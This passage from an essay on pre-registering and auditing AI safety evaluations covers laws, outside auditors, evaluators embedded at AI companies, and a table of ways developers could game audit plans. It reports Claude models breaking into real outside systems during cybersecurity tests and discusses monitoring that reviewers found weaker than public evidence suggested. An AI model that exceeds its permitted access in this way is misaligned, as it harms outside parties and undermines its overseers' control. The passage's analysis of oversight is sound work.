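Registered reports make several of the usual tricks harder because reviewers have already read the plan closely, there is one approved version, and the researchers can't lose the publication by reporting a null result. Peer-reviewed plans seem to leave fewer choices open, and the three comparisons that found fewer positive results in registered work all included registered reports. But researchers choose this format themselves and may use it for their riskier ideas, which would lower the share of positive results even if the format did nothing to reduce bias.

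A registered report removes a researcher's reason to want a particular result, because publication no longer depends on it. A developer could follow the same procedure by having an outside body approve its audit plan and publish the result either way. But the developer would still want a favorable result, because it wants to release the model, and the audit would be pointless if release didn't depend on the result. After approving an audit plan, reviewers would therefore need to check the developer's conduct more closely than a journal checks a researcher's.

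### Automated checks

A language model can compare two documents in minutes instead of hours, so lack of time could stop being an excuse for skipping the comparison. Judging what a discrepancy means is harder, as Dong found. A checker could flag "8 of 940 prompts" when the plan specified 1,000, and a person could then decide whether the developer had a good reason to drop 60.

An automated check also covers only the records it receives. Anthropic learned this in 2026 after its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent that did the searching missed a set of transcripts that belonged in the scan.

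Anthropic found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing records for METR led Anthropic to find its own mistake before METR had checked anything. This suggests that outside checks can help even when the outsider is busy or not very good.

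### What the law makes a developer record

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or about its compliance with the framework. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

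Readers learn from this when the framework changed and the developer's reason for changing it, which is a good part of what they need from an amendment. But they don't necessarily learn which test results the developer had already seen, and without that they can't tell a sensible update from a threshold moved to let a model through.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks for a changelog with each new version of a framework, giving the version number, the date, and how and why the developer changed it, so that the sequence of changes is easier to follow. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), a signatory must also decide and document who will assess its processes for managing serious risks,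 and report the results to its board or an equivalent body.

Gomez and colleagues suggest giving this job to internal auditors, who are employees or contractors that report directly to the board and can in principle see everything, including test results and staff interviews. They could find an abandoned audit that no outsider would hear about. But they work for the company, so their independence depends on how much the board wants to know. Gomez's team wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of anyone providing assurance that developers comply with their own safety frameworks.

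Both sets of rules hold a developer to a document the developer writes. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, vague wording in OpenAI's framework left its compliance in doubt. A company can also write a second, looser document for legal purposes, as OpenAI did for the California law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports a similar criticism of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin of Encode, who says the company set up a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main safety policy, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

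That defence is reasonable for a company that expects its tests to change every few months. It also means that perfect compliance with the legal document is weak evidence that the company kept the stricter promises in the other one.

### What an outside auditor could rule out

Published reports on AI evaluations rarely contain enough for a reader to check how independent the evaluations were. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much context they gave. Seventeen scored zero on how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and 13 scored zero on the evaluators' access and resources. Many were developers' reports on their own models, where readers can guess who paid, but all seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, also scored zero on selection and payment. The scores cover only what the reports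 disclosed, so a zero doesn't mean anything improper happened.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) makes a much larger proposal, in which outside auditors with secure access to confidential records would verify developers' safety claims. It recommends pre-registration as one way to make audits rigorous. The auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, so a developer couldn't give them a test it had already passed.

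Two of their other recommendations deal with problems that a plan can't solve alone. The first is standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Hiring three auditors and publishing only the most favourable report is like registering three plans and reporting only the best result. The second is that each audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. For example, a clean result would expire if the developer kept training the model after the audit.

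Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they say matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider the top two technically and organisationally out of reach for now. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

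This seriously limits pre-registration. An auditor at the lowest level can tell that a plan is vague by reading it. But a developer could deceive its auditor by running five audits and mentioning only one, and according to the paper, nobody can yet rule that out. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get work from a system like this, so they deserve credit for not overselling it.

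### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside the companies. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and share their conclusions.

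METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in set categories, which according to CNA include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

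UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A reader who sees only favourable reviews from the bottom tier therefore can't tell whether unfavourable ones went unpublished.

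OpenAI announced its version in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If a developer publishes a clean audit at launch and a delay holds back the assessor's doubts for two months, many customers will have bought the product before those doubts are public.

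Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't decline its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Still, someone with this kind of access could check things that readers of a published audit can't: when the developer first ran a probe, how many layers it tried, and whether the tested checkpoint was the one it released.

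### What METR saw and readers did not

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much difference confidential evidence makes. The report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the part about models pursuing unwanted aims. The reviewers read the internal version of the report but had no other special access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked it.

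Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who carefully read everything Anthropic released would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. This is only one case, and Anthropic may have had good security reasons for the omissions, but outside checks are supposed to catch exactly this error. Readers now know that METR disagreed, though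 they can't see the examples and judge for themselves.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, went into more depth than the previous review but gave readers less to check. It drew on extensive internal data that Anthropic shared about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

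Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's work, and it redacted heavily. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up AI development too.

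Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a real safety concern. But readers then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR doesn't sell the models and was at least free to disclose that its conclusions depended on hidden evidence. Both reviews began before Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, so they don't show how the narrower redaction rules will work.

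Ordinary records of what changed can be useful. The table of contents in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has entries for changes to two danger thresholds since the previous report, so readers know to look for them. When Anthropic revised its February risk report, METR (2026) published reviews of both versions. An appendix explains how the two reviews differed, so readers can see what changed without comparing the documents line by line.

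### Matching the record to the failure

An imperfect check can still make clean results more informative. Suppose half of developers run one audit and the other half secretly run five and report the best, with the same pass rates and 10% starting risk as before. A model with a clean result has a 4.9% chance of being faulty. If a check exposes 80% of the developers who ran five, and customers ignore those developers' results, the risk among the remaining models with clean results falls to 3.3%.

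The checker can examine a random sample of audits rather than all of them. If it opens the full records of a quarter of the audits, and a developer has misreported eight, it has a 90% chance of examining at least one of those eight. This works only if the records are complete and the developer can't tell in advance which audits the checker will choose.

The table shows which records would expose each way of getting around a plan. Nobody has tested these checks on pre-registered safety audits, so the table is an inference from the cases in science and from what evaluators inside AI companies can now see. The last column also reflects the limits of time stamps and public lists of plans.

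| Failure | Record that would reveal it | Who would need to hold it | What would still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is too vague to bind | The full plan, with every open choice marked before the audit starts | A reviewer or regulator who can send it back | A precise plan for a test that can't detect the fault |
| The developer departs from the plan without saying so | The plan, the raw results, the code and the hash of the tested checkpoint | An outside auditor, or an evaluator inside the company | A change the developer discloses but justifies with a false reason |
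| The developer registers the plan after seeing results | A log of every earlier test on the model and its checkpoints, which the developer can't edit | An outside body that receives entries as the tests run | Tests run outside the logged systems, and lessons from earlier models |
| The developer registers several plans and reports one | A numbered public list of plans and results, plus the company's own records of computing jobs | A public registry for the list, and an auditor for the job records | Informal tests too small to stand out in the job records, and audits by contractors on their own machines |
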